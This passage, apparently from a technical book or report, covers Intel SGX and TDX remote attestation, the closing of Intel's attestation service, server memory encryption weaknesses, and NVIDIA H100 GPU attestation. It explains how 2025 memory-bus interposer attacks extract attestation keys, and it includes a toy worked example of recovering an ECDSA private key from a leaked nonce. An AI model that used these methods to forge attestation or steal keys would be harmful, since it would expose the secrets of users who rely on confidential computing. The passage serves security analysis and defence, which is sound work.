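3. The Quoting Enclave asks the processor for a local report that includes a hash of the new public key. The Provisioning Certification Enclave checks that the report comes from the same machine and signs it with the PCK. The signed report acts as a certificate for the attestation key.
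4. An application's enclave asks for a quote. The Quoting Enclave checks that enclave's local report, as in the original design, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows the signatures back to Intel. The attestation key signed the quote, the PCK signed the report on the attestation key, and Intel signed the PCK certificate.

A complete chain shows that the machine is genuine, but the machine may still be unpatched, or Intel may have revoked its certificate. According to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), a verifier also needs revocation lists, the identity of Intel's current Quoting Enclave, and TCB information, all of which Intel publishes. The TCB information gives the security versions that count as current for each type of processor. The PCK changes with the processor's security version, so an updated server needs a new certificate.

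Version 4 of Intel's PCS interface also lists the security advisories that apply to each out-of-date version, so a verifier can see which known flaws a server still has. Secret Network's developers lacked this information in 2022, when they had to ask Intel which EPID groups contained vulnerable machines.

Many cloud companies don't let their servers connect to the internet. According to Intel's orientation guide, an operator can download the certificates and lists and store them in a local cache. Servers can then produce and check quotes without contacting Intel, if the operator refreshes each item before it expires.

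The company whose servers a customer wants to check may also run the cache. It can't alter the cached data without invalidating Intel's signatures, but it could keep supplying an old revocation list until the list expires. A cautious customer can download the lists directly from Intel.

According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), DCAP also requires Flexible Launch Control, which lets a machine's owner, instead of Intel, decide which enclaves may start. Costan and Devadas had objected to Intel having this power. A company can also write its own Quoting Enclave, but it must still use Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave. The certificate service required a free account but no additional licence.

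### Servers with several processors

Large servers often contain two or more processors, and the operating system can move a program between them. Each processor has its own root keys, so an enclave that moved would lose access to its sealed data. Johnson and colleagues solved this by having the processors generate a set of shared platform keys when the server first starts. Each processor encrypts a copy of these keys with its own hardware key and stores the encrypted copy for the next restart.

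Intel can't recognise these new keys because it didn't create them. The processors therefore produce a signed list of themselves, along with the platform's new provisioning root key, and the operator sends both to an Intel registration service. The service checks the processors and issues the PCK certificates. Anyone who adds a processor later needs Intel's signed approval before the existing processors will share their keys with the new one.

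A server can use only one registration service at a time, because the service obtains the provisioning root key. To switch services, the owner must delete the platform keys and start again.

### DCAP compared with EPID

| | EPID | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Verifiers learn only which group signed | Verifiers can identify the machine |
| Who checks a quote | Intel, through IAS | Anyone with the certificates and current data |
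| Revoking one machine | Intel needs its private key or a fraudulent signature | Intel puts its certificate on a revocation list |
| What depends on Intel | Group membership, updates and every verdict | Certificates, updates and security data |

In a data centre, losing anonymity is mostly an advantage. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* recommends DCAP for environments that do not permit anonymous machines. An operator can give customers a list of its servers in advance, so they can reject quotes from any other machine. Signal's users could not have checked servers this way under EPID.

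Identifying a machine makes revocation simpler, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a key was stolen. A quote signed with a stolen attestation key still passes every check until someone notices a problem and Intel or the verifier blocks the machine. A customer's list of approved servers doesn't stop a thief whose key came from a server on that list.

Swami had complained that under EPID, a relying party had to trust Intel's verdict on a signature it could not read. DCAP resolves this but gives each verifier more work. With IAS, Intel could change the verdict for all users at once. With DCAP, a security update has no effect on a verifier that keeps using old TCB data, and every verifier has to write its own policy for out-of-date machines.

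DCAP removes Intel from the checking of individual quotes, but verifiers still have to trust Intel, as they did under EPID. Intel could choose to deceive them, or a government could compel it to. It could certify a PCK that belongs to no real processor. Since it has the provisioning root keys, it could also in principle compute the PCK of a genuine server.

### Intel closes its attestation service

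Intel ran both IAS and DCAP for several years. According to Intel, its small Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 server processors worked with either, but the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, its main server line from 2021, supported only DCAP.

Intel discontinued IAS, including every active version of its interface, on April 2, 2025. In its end-of-life notice, Intel told customers to move before that date. The notice describes the September 29, 2024 restriction of IAS's development version as already in effect, so customers probably had no more than about six months to move.

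Intel said many of the products that used IAS had reached or were nearing the end of their servicing period, and that its recent products used only DCAP. Customers could replace IAS by building their own verification with DCAP or by using Intel Trust Authority, a hosted service that checks quotes for them. In 2018 Intel had said it did not intend to build a service from the DCAP components. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), Trust Authority can check a protected virtual machine and an NVIDIA graphics processor together.

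Neither alternative helped PCs that supported only EPID, because ECDSA is now the only form of SGX attestation. These PCs can still run enclaves and open data they sealed earlier, but they can no longer prove anything to a new service, because only Intel could read their EPID signatures and it has stopped checking them. A film player that already has its keys may keep working, but a server that relied on IAS cannot approve a new PC.

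The closure also made stolen EPID keys much less useful. A thief can still sign a false quote with one, but can't get Intel to approve it. Secrets already obtained with such keys remain exposed.

DCAP users also have to keep up with changes to Intel's interfaces. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, an Intel moderator announced that the company had extended the retirement date for both versions from October 31, 2025 to April 30, 2026. Version 4 had been available since 2021. Software that still depends on a retired version cannot fetch new certificates or revocation lists from it, and its cached copies eventually expire.

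### Why PC enclaves had so little memory

According to Intel, SGX could protect at most 256 MB of memory before the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors. Enclaves could use only part of the protected memory, about 96 MB on a machine that set aside 128 MB.

Much of the remainder held data that the processor used to detect tampering. *SecScale* (2024), a design for protecting larger enclaves, describes how this worked. The processor kept a counter for each block of enclave memory, increased it whenever the block changed, and used it in the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced different encrypted versions. The processor also stored authentication codes that revealed any alteration.

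An attacker with access to the memory chips could instead attempt a replay by saving an old block with its counter and code, then restoring all three later. To detect this, the processor arranged the counters in a tree, with each node holding counters for the nodes below it. It kept the top of the tree on its own chip, where the attacker could not replace it with an older copy.

Protecting more memory required a taller tree. Johnson and colleagues calculated that each additional level multiplied the protected memory by eight, so going from 128 MB to 512 GB would have taken four more levels (128 MB × 8⁴ = 512 GB). The processor would often have had to fetch data from these extra levels to verify what it had read. Studies had already found that the tree slowed programs that used enclave memory heavily. The tree also took up memory that cloud companies had paid for.

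Intel had expected enclaves to be small, but developers had begun putting whole applications into them. When a program needed more memory than SGX could protect, the operating system had to keep moving encrypted pages in and out of protected memory. Ron Perez, an Intel security specialist quoted in CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features*, said larger enclaves would greatly reduce this movement, which had been a major cause of slow performance.

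### What servers gave up for larger enclaves

Intel removed the tree from its Xeon Scalable processors and adopted AES-XTS, a standard form of memory encryption that doesn't use counters. A 3rd-generation processor can protect 512 GB, and a server with two can protect 1 TB. Some 4th-generation models also protect 512 GB, while others are limited to 128 GB. Intel lists 512 GB for several Xeon 6 processors, which it began selling in 2024.

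AES-XTS encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. The result depends on the contents, the address and the key, so the same contents at the same address always produce the same encrypted block. Suppose that an enclave records a series of decisions at one address. The first byte of each encrypted block might look like this:

| Write | Decision | With counters | With AES-XTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | 7C | 41 |
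| 2 | Refuse | E9 | B6 |
| 3 | Approve | 05 | 41 |

With AES-XTS, someone watching the memory bus can tell that the first and third decisions were the same. An observer who knows the first decision therefore knows the third. Intel (2026) describes how a physical attacker can build a dictionary of such blocks for each location in memory. The attacker could also save the first block and put it back after the second write. The enclave would then read "approve" where it had written "refuse", and without the tree the processor would not detect the change.

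Intel advises developers to add fresh random values to sensitive data on every write, which uses extra memory. Adding a random value only once makes the dictionary larger but does not prevent the attack.

The tree had also protected enclaves against some software attacks, so Intel needed substitutes. Johnson and colleagues were most concerned about aliasing, in which two system addresses refer to the same physical memory. SGX checks the address that a program uses, so malicious software might reach an enclave's data through another address that SGX doesn't recognise as protected. They added two defences:

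- **Aliases from ordinary memory.** The processor uses a spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory to mark data written by an enclave. Ordinary software that reads marked data gets a fixed value. If an enclave finds unmarked data where its own should be, the processor assumes that it is under attack and disables SGX.
- **Aliases within enclave memory.** The mark can't help here because both addresses belong to protected memory. Intel's firmware instead checks for overlapping addresses each time the server starts, before it enables SGX.

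Since its 5th-generation Xeon processors, Intel has also offered an optional integrity mode, which adds a 28-bit authentication code to each 64-byte line of memory. The code takes space that would otherwise help correct memory errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. The mode has no counters, so an attacker can still restore an old line along with its old code without being detected.

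Intel's two papers on memory protection make these claims for the different designs:

| Does it protect against... | PC SGX | Server SGX | Server SGX with integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads, alters or replays memory? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical attackers who read memory? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Physical attackers who alter memory? | Yes | No | Partly |
| Physical attackers who replay old memory? | Yes | No | No |

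AES-XTS partly prevents attackers from reading the data. It protects against an attacker who sees each encrypted block only once, for instance by removing the memory from a server, but not against one who watches the blocks change. In 2025, researchers used this weakness to extract attestation keys.

Johnson and colleagues published most of this comparison in 2021, so Intel did not hide the change. But Intel kept the SGX name and deliberately left the programming interface the same, so a developer could move an enclave to a server without noticing that the protection was weaker. An Intel support article still describes enclave memory as "integrity-protected", without qualification.

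The decision also fits poorly with one of Intel's stated reasons for bringing SGX to the cloud. Johnson and colleagues wrote that cloud companies wanted to tell customers they did not have to trust the company with their data. But a cloud company controls the buildings and employs the people who handle the memory, so without full protection from physical attacks, its customers still have to trust its staff and its on-site security. That may be acceptable to a hospital whose main fear is a remote hacker, but it is a serious gap for anyone who considers the server's owner an adversary.

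### Confidential virtual machines

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the hypervisor and the cloud company's administrators. Intel calls the protected machine a trust domain, and the general term is a confidential virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP serves the same purpose. Customers can run existing software in a confidential virtual machine without splitting it into trusted and untrusted parts, a step that SGX was designed to require.

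*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains how the protection works. The processor encrypts each trust domain's private memory with a separate random key. If the hypervisor reads that memory, it gets zeros. If it writes to that memory, the processor detects the change when the trust domain next reads it, and an Intel-supplied program called the TDX module shuts the trust domain down. TDX uses the same AES-XTS encryption as server SGX and has the same limits against physical attackers.

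The TDX module uses the SHA-384 hash function to measure a new trust domain's initial contents, mainly its startup firmware. Four other registers, which work like those of a TPM, hold measurements of software loaded later, such as the operating system.

The verifier therefore has to judge an entire operating system again, which SGX had avoided. The task is easier than it was with PCs, though, because a customer who chooses the operating system for a cloud machine can work out the expected measurements in advance.

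Intel built TDX attestation on SGX. The processor produces a report on the trust domain, and only an enclave on the same machine can check that report. An SGX enclave called the Quoting Enclave checks the report and signs it to make a quote. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes, the Provisioning Certification Enclave certifies the Quoting Enclave's attestation key with the PCK, and Intel certifies the PCK. Intel publishes separate TCB information for SGX and TDX but signs both sets with the same certificate.

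A server therefore has to run SGX enclaves to attest a TDX virtual machine. An attacker who steals the server's PCK can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign false quotes about virtual machines as well as enclaves. Customers who never use SGX directly still depend on it to protect the PCK.

### Downfall

In August 2023 Daniel Moghimi of the University of California, San Diego disclosed another software attack that could read enclave secrets. It exploited gather, an instruction that collects values from scattered memory locations into one wide register. Moghimi found in *Downfall* that gather could transiently pass on old data that another program had left in an internal buffer.

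The attack worked on enclaves because the processor saves and restores their registers through the same buffer when it interrupts them. Moghimi stopped an enclave just after it loaded its sealing key into a register, then made the processor interrupt it repeatedly at the same instruction, exposing the registers each time. He collected data for ten seconds per quarter of the 16-byte key, and sometimes had to repeat the attack when unrelated data obscured the result.

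Moghimi ran this demonstration on a Kaby Lake PC processor with hyper-threading disabled and the latest microcode. He argued that it broke attestation because EPID machines protect their attestation keys with a sealing key, as the Foreshadow researchers had shown. He did not report decrypting an attestation key or forging a quote.

Downfall therefore did not yield a server's attestation key. A similar attack on an unpatched server's enclaves was plausible, because Moghimi tested the underlying leak on processors that included a Xeon Silver 4314, from the generation that introduced DCAP to Intel's main server line. He did not demonstrate such an attack. Intel told him that newer processors, including its 4th-generation Xeons, did not have the flaw.

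Moghimi had reported the flaw in August 2022, and Intel asked him to keep it secret for about a year. Intel planned to release new microcode when he published, to stop the gather instruction from passing on transient data. Moghimi pointed out that a patch alone would not be enough, because a machine could not prove to a remote verifier that it had the fix until Intel revoked keys and carried out a TCB recovery.

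## Physical attacks on server attestation keys, 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on server enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel could fix Downfall with new microcode, but it did not consider these attacks flaws it had to fix. Each attack used an interposer, a circuit placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic between them. The researchers used this cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel servers, in one case from a fully updated server.

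### How a repeated ciphertext reveals a value

Server SGX and TDX both encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which produces the same encrypted result, or ciphertext, each time the same value is written to the same address. Someone observing the memory bus can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address, even though they can't decrypt it.

Suppose that a program repeatedly stores a digit from 0 to 3 at one address. The observer watches while the program stores digits that the observer already knows, and writes down what appears on the bus:

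| Digit | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5E |
| 1 | C3 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | A7 |

This is a dictionary for that address. If the program later stores three secret digits there and the observer sees 19, A7 and C3, the observer can tell without the encryption key that the digits are 2, 3 and 1.

Real blocks are 16 bytes long, but the method works the same way whenever the program chooses from a small set of values. It fails when the value could be anything, because a 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. A private signing key is a random number longer than one block, so an attacker can't look it up in a dictionary. The attacker can instead watch the enclave make a signature, because the calculation uses another secret number a few bits at a time.

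### From a one-time number to the private key

DCAP's signatures use ECDSA. For each signature, the signer picks a random number *k* and uses it only once. A calculation with *k* on a public curve gives a number *r*, and the signer then computes

*s = (h + r·d) / k* (mod *n*)

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public prime. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, and anyone with the message can compute *h*. Someone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

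*d = (s·k − h) / r* (mod *n*)

The one-time number in an EPID signature had the same weakness, which CacheQuote exploited.

The leak occurs while the software computes *r*, which requires multiplying a fixed point on the curve by *k*, a very large number. To save time, the software first prepares a table of small multiples of the point. It then works through *k* a few bits at a time and picks the table entry that matches each group of bits. Anyone who knows which entries it picked, and in what order, can work out *k*.

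Suppose the secret digits 2, 3 and 1 in the example were the numbers of the table entries. In binary they are 10, 11 and 01, so *k* is 101101, or 45. Suppose also that *n* is 61, the message's hash is 20, and the signature contains *r* = 9 and *s* = 54. These numbers are made up and don't come from a real curve. The attacker multiplies 54 by 45 to get 2,430, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 61. Subtracting the hash leaves 31. The private key is the number that, when multiplied by 9, leaves a remainder of 31 after division by 61. It is 17, because 9 × 17 = 153 = 2 × 61 + 31.

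*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the last of the three attacks, describes using this method against Intel's own signing code. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts of the table's entries, then matched the value the enclave was using to one of them. Ciphertexts can be meaningfully compared only if they come from the same address, because the address affects the encryption. The researchers needed only one signature, whereas CacheQuote had needed thousands.

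Making signing code constant-time, the usual defence against side channels, doesn't prevent this. Constant-time code takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is, but it still has to store the value it has selected, and the observer recognises that value by its ciphertext.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

The attacks differed in whether the interposer changed the traffic (active) or only read it (passive), and in whether the server memory was DDR4 or the newer DDR5. The costs below come from KU Leuven, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Chuang and colleagues. The lists of processors come from *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's announcement about the third attack.

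| Attack | Interposer | Memory | Equipment cost | Intel servers affected | Intel key extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Active | DDR4 | Under €50 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Platform provisioning key |
| WireTap | Passive | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Passive | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Provisioning certification key (PCK) |

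Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, relied on aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same place in memory. Some of the same researchers had used aliasing in an earlier attack, BadRAM, which broke the attestation of AMD's confidential virtual machines using one-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025, *BadRAM*). AMD then added a check for aliases at startup, which Intel's servers also perform.

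The new interposer got past these checks by passing addresses on correctly during startup and creating aliases later, while the server was running. Johnson and colleagues had recognised this gap, writing that they could not add hardware to detect aliases between two enclave addresses at run time.

Such an alias is dangerous because SGX encrypts all enclaves on a server with the same key. A check on the address an enclave uses keeps it from reading another enclave's memory, and an alias gets around that check. Intel acknowledges that the team gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The team used this access to extract the server's provisioning key, and also bypassed attestation on up-to-date AMD servers.

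With write access, the attackers could alter an enclave after it had started, which Foreshadow had not allowed. The enclave's quote would still contain the original measurement, because SGX measures a program only as it loads, so a server owner who can do this may not need to forge a quote.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only needed to read encrypted memory traffic. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts and recovered the attestation key that a server uses to sign its DCAP quotes. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, which summarises SecurityWeek's reporting. The article also lists Secret Network and Phala, both networks for confidential smart contracts, as systems that someone with a stolen key could enter.

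### TEE.fail on a fully updated server

Intel's newer servers use DDR5 memory, which runs faster than DDR4. Nobody had publicly shown an attack of this kind on DDR5 until October 28, 2025, when Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. It extended WireTap to these servers. The Hacker News (2025) describes the equipment as off-the-shelf electronics. The researchers bought it second-hand and say hobbyists could do the same.

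The attack also required control of the server's operating system. The researchers used that control to pause enclaves at chosen moments and to force their data out of the processor's caches, since data that stays inside the processor does not appear on the bus. The threat model for SGX and TDX covers an attacker who controls the operating system, but not the physical part of this attack.

The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. They recovered the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) by observing the enclave make one signature on a 5th-generation Xeon server.

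A stolen PCK is more useful than the attestation key that WireTap recovered, because the thief can use it to certify new attestation keys without running Intel's Quoting Enclave. Those keys can sign any SGX or TDX report, even one whose measurements match no program ever loaded. The server in the experiment had DCAP's best status, UpToDate, so quotes made with its PCK received the same status. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously extracted an attestation key from a TDX machine with this status.

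The attack's duration is less certain. A press account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack, but the researchers' poster gives no time. The duration hardly matters once the thief has extracted the key, because the thief can then sign false quotes on any computer.

Chuang and colleagues tested what a forger could do to real systems. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and handles millions of dollars' worth each month. Its operators are not supposed to see pending transactions, because anyone who knows a large purchase is coming can buy first and profit from the price rise. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors while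 running the work without protection.

They attacked Secret Network differently, by reading a node's private key directly from the network's own enclave as the enclave used it. That gave them the network's master key. They could instead have used the stolen PCK to register a false node. The theft did not involve Intel's enclaves, so better protection for the PCK would not have prevented it.

### AMD servers

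Repeated ciphertexts had already been a problem for AMD's confidential virtual machines, because a malicious hypervisor could read their encrypted memory in software, without an interposer, and look for repetitions. AMD responded with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 server processors that stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted data. An attacker with an interposer can still read the ciphertext on the memory bus.

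Chuang and colleagues used their interposer on a Zen 5 machine to extract signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The keys belonged to an application, so this experiment did not give the researchers AMD's attestation key.

AMD keeps its attestation secrets on a separate security processor, the kind of arrangement Silberstein recommended after Foreshadow. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on that processor in EPYC Milan, an older AMD server line. A flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware let the researchers run their own code on it. Weak access controls on the chip's fuses then let them read the secret seed from which AMD derives the machine's attestation key.

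The attestation key changes with the firmware version so that a machine can prove it has been updated. Anyone with the seed can compute the key for any version, including a patched one the machine isn't running. Using a separate processor removes the danger of shared caches, but the secret's safety then depends on that processor's firmware.

### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigations. Intel also said physical attacks were out of scope, first after Battering RAM and WireTap and again after TEE.fail. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, because its memory encryption had never offered full protection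 against physical attackers.

Intel can document this. Johnson and colleagues had already written in 2021 that SGX does not protect against an attacker who watches encrypted data change, which is the method used in WireTap and TEE.fail.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre. To use TEE.fail against a server that a hospital rents there, an intruder would have to enter the building, install equipment and take over the operating system. The cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and its customers already rely on these in other ways.

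Excluding physical attacks from the threat model removes most of the protection when the machine's owner is the adversary, because the owner can open the machine, controls its operating system and has as much time as needed. Many blockchain projects are in this position. They use enclaves because they don't want to trust operators, but server enclaves depend on the operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues describe such networks as permissionless, meaning that anyone can join from anywhere by presenting a good attestation result.

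Even customers of an honest cloud company are somewhat exposed if their software accepts any genuine Intel server. A thief can buy a server of the same type, extract its PCK at home and forge quotes that describe the customer's approved program, all without breaking into the data centre. If he can also divert the customer's connection to his own machine, the customer's software will send him its secrets. The system's security therefore depends on the physical protection of every server its policy accepts, wherever that server is.

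Earlier work had put the cost of watching a server's memory at around $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues. Blockchain projects had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory exercises, but that position is hard to defend now that the equipment costs under $1,000.

Intel advises verifiers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates. This advice is sound, but it means a verifier now needs both a quote and evidence of who holds the machine.

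DCAP's status codes can't show the risk either. UpToDate means that a server has all the security updates Intel requires. No update prevents bus observation, so a server with an interposer attached receives the same status as one in a locked room.

### PCs had stronger protection

Intel had once made a stronger claim for SGX on PCs, that it protected enclave data even from an attacker with a memory probe. The claim was plausible for the kind of attack that succeeded in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for coping with physical attacks, explains that SGX on PCs resisted that kind of attack because an input to its encryption changed on every write.

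An attacker observing the memory bus could still learn some secrets from PC SGX. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* in 2020, before Intel released the new server design. Their attack used the unencrypted addresses, as Costan and Devadas had thought possible. It worked only on programs whose pattern of memory use depended on their secrets, so developers could in principle defend against it. It did not let the attacker recognise the contents of memory.

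A PC that played films therefore had better protection against a bus probe than the Xeon servers that replaced it as Intel's main SGX product. This protection was meant to stop attackers such as the PC's owner, whom film studios saw as a possible thief.

### Why microcode cannot fix it

Microcode controls how a processor carries out instructions. A separate circuit, the memory encryption engine, encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change this engine. Changing it would require new circuitry in the processor.

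Intel could still rewrite its Provisioning Certification Enclave to mix fresh random values into everything it stores while signing, as Intel advises other developers to do. This might protect the PCK, but every other enclave and virtual machine with a secret would need the same change. Without it, they would remain exposed to thefts like that of Secret Network's master key. For a confidential virtual machine, this would include changing an operating system and libraries that the customer did not write.

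The integrity mode on newer Xeons checks each line of memory against an authentication code. If they don't match, the processor either supplies a fixed pattern or raises an exception, according to *TME-Box* (2024). Intel says this can help against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM, but the mode is available only from the 5th generation, so owners of the 3rd-generation servers that Battering RAM targeted can't turn it on. The mode also doesn't help against WireTap or TEE.fail, because a passive interposer doesn't alter the data in memory and every code still matches.

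Replacing a stolen key is only a temporary remedy. In the Intel support forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user named Elod asked what an owner should do after an attack like TEE.fail and whether that included a full TCB recovery. Intel can revoke the PCK's certificate once it knows of the theft. On a server with several processors, the owner can also delete the platform keys and register new ones. Either measure helps an honest owner recover from an intruder's attack, but a dishonest owner can install the updates, obtain the new PCK and extract it the same way.

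### What new hardware would need

To defeat a dictionary, the encryption engine must use an input that changes on every write, such as a counter. Intel already does something similar in the same servers for the exposed wires that carry enclave data between processors. Johnson and colleagues protected this link with counter-based encryption that also detects tampering and replay.

A link is easier to protect than memory because the processors at both ends can count the messages. An ordinary memory module only stores what it receives, so the processor would have to keep a separate counter for every 64-byte line. For 512 GB of memory, that is about 8.6 billion counters. At 8 bytes each, they would fill 64 GB, much more than fits on the processor's chip.

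The counters would therefore have to be stored in the memory modules too. This would still stop passive attacks like WireTap and TEE.fail, since seeing a counter does not help an observer decrypt the data. But an active attacker could restore an old counter along with old data. To prevent this, the processor would also need authentication codes and a way to check that the counters are current. The integrity tree did this check before Intel dropped it to save time and memory.

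De Meulemeester and colleagues consider strong cryptography of this kind one of two principled remedies, and note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. Researchers are still trying to reduce its overhead. *SecScale*, for example, is a server design intended to restore replay protection without limiting enclaves to the small sizes that PCs supported.

Their other remedy is to integrate the memory closely with the processor, which would leave no accessible wires for an interposer. They point out that this is inflexible and limits how much memory a machine can have. A cloud company could no longer choose the amount of memory for each server or replace a faulty module, and large virtual machines might not fit.

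A third approach is to build security functions into the memory module as well as the processor. *YAVIN* (2026), a research design for edge devices (computers placed near the equipment or people they serve), gives each a trusted execution environment. The two maintain a shared cryptographic state and authenticate their messages over a bus that the design assumes is hostile. This arrangement would resemble the protected link between Intel's processors. A verifier would have to trust the memory's maker as well as the processor's, which would enlarge the trusted computing base. A design for edge devices would also need considerable work before it suited a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

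None of these designs would help soon. Chuang and colleagues expect bus attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future, and *TEE Anchor* says waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Even if Intel put a better encryption engine in its next Xeon, the servers already sold would keep the current one. A verifier worried about a dishonest owner would have to reject all quotes from those servers or get separate evidence that nobody had tampered with the machine.

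## How GPU attestation depends on the CPU

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect on their own. In 2023 NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its H100 GPU, which has its own attestation key. This mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU). A customer can use the GPU's key to verify the GPU, but needs the CPU's quote to learn what program is using it. In 2025 Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's part of this evidence and passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU.

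### The GPU's key and firmware

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the system, and most of the software is closed-source. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together a more detailed account by monitoring the drivers on an H100 server and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. Only a dedicated security processor inside the GPU can use this key. Intel, by contrast, handled its attestation keys in enclaves that shared a processor with other programs.

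When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware, and signs a certificate for that key with the Device Identity Key. The Device Identity Key therefore has much the same role as Intel's PCK, and a thief could misuse it in the same way.

A verifier checks the GPU as follows:

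1. It fetches the GPU's chain of five certificates. It replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the GPU. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, the GPU includes the verifier's random number, or nonce, and signs the report with its attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
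4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

### Local checks and NVIDIA's service

Customers can run these checks themselves with a verifier program in the virtual machine, although the verifier still contacts NVIDIA for the list of correct values and certificate statuses. They can also use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Software in the virtual machine then only collects the GPU's evidence, and NVIDIA checks it and returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA recommends NRAS in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

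A local verifier runs inside the virtual machine, so a remote customer can trust its verdict only as far as they trust the CPU's quote for that machine. NVIDIA signs an NRAS verdict, so the customer can check it without trusting the machine that forwarded it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verdict contains the nonce, an overall pass or fail, and separate results for items such as the driver's reference values and the firmware's certificates.

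With NRAS, as with Intel's old IAS, the manufacturer judges its own hardware. But NVIDIA's customers can also check a signature themselves, which IAS users could not.

Intel Trust Authority checks the CPU's TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, and puts both results in one signed token. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, even if the CPU's quote is valid.

### The encrypted link

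Data travels between the CPU and the GPU over PCIe, a standard connection inside the server. NVIDIA assumes that an attacker can watch and alter this traffic, so its driver in the virtual machine sets up a shared secret with the GPU. Both derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in unprotected memory called a staging buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it internally.

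This encryption uses a counter that increases with every message, so someone with an interposer on this link could not build a dictionary of ciphertexts or replay old messages.

Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs code and data in plaintext in its memory to process them, although *C8s* (2026), a design for managing groups of confidential servers, describes NVIDIA's protected mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU. Access controls and the chip's construction protect this memory. It is in the same package as the processor, the kind of close integration that De Meulemeester and colleagues proposed for CPUs. NVIDIA does not claim to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes inside it, though Gu and colleagues think such an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

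The researchers also tested how much a malicious host could still see in protected mode, when the GPU is supposed to hide most of its control registers. They read all 4.2 million positions in the register area, and 1,042 returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA does not document these registers, so the researchers could not say whether any of them were dangerous.

The driver encrypted the contents of commands sent over the link but left their headers readable. A malicious host could use the headers to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could not fully check how the link protects users' data and model weights, because these pass through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. They saw CUDA request encryption keys and had to infer the rest. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

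### From Hopper to Blackwell

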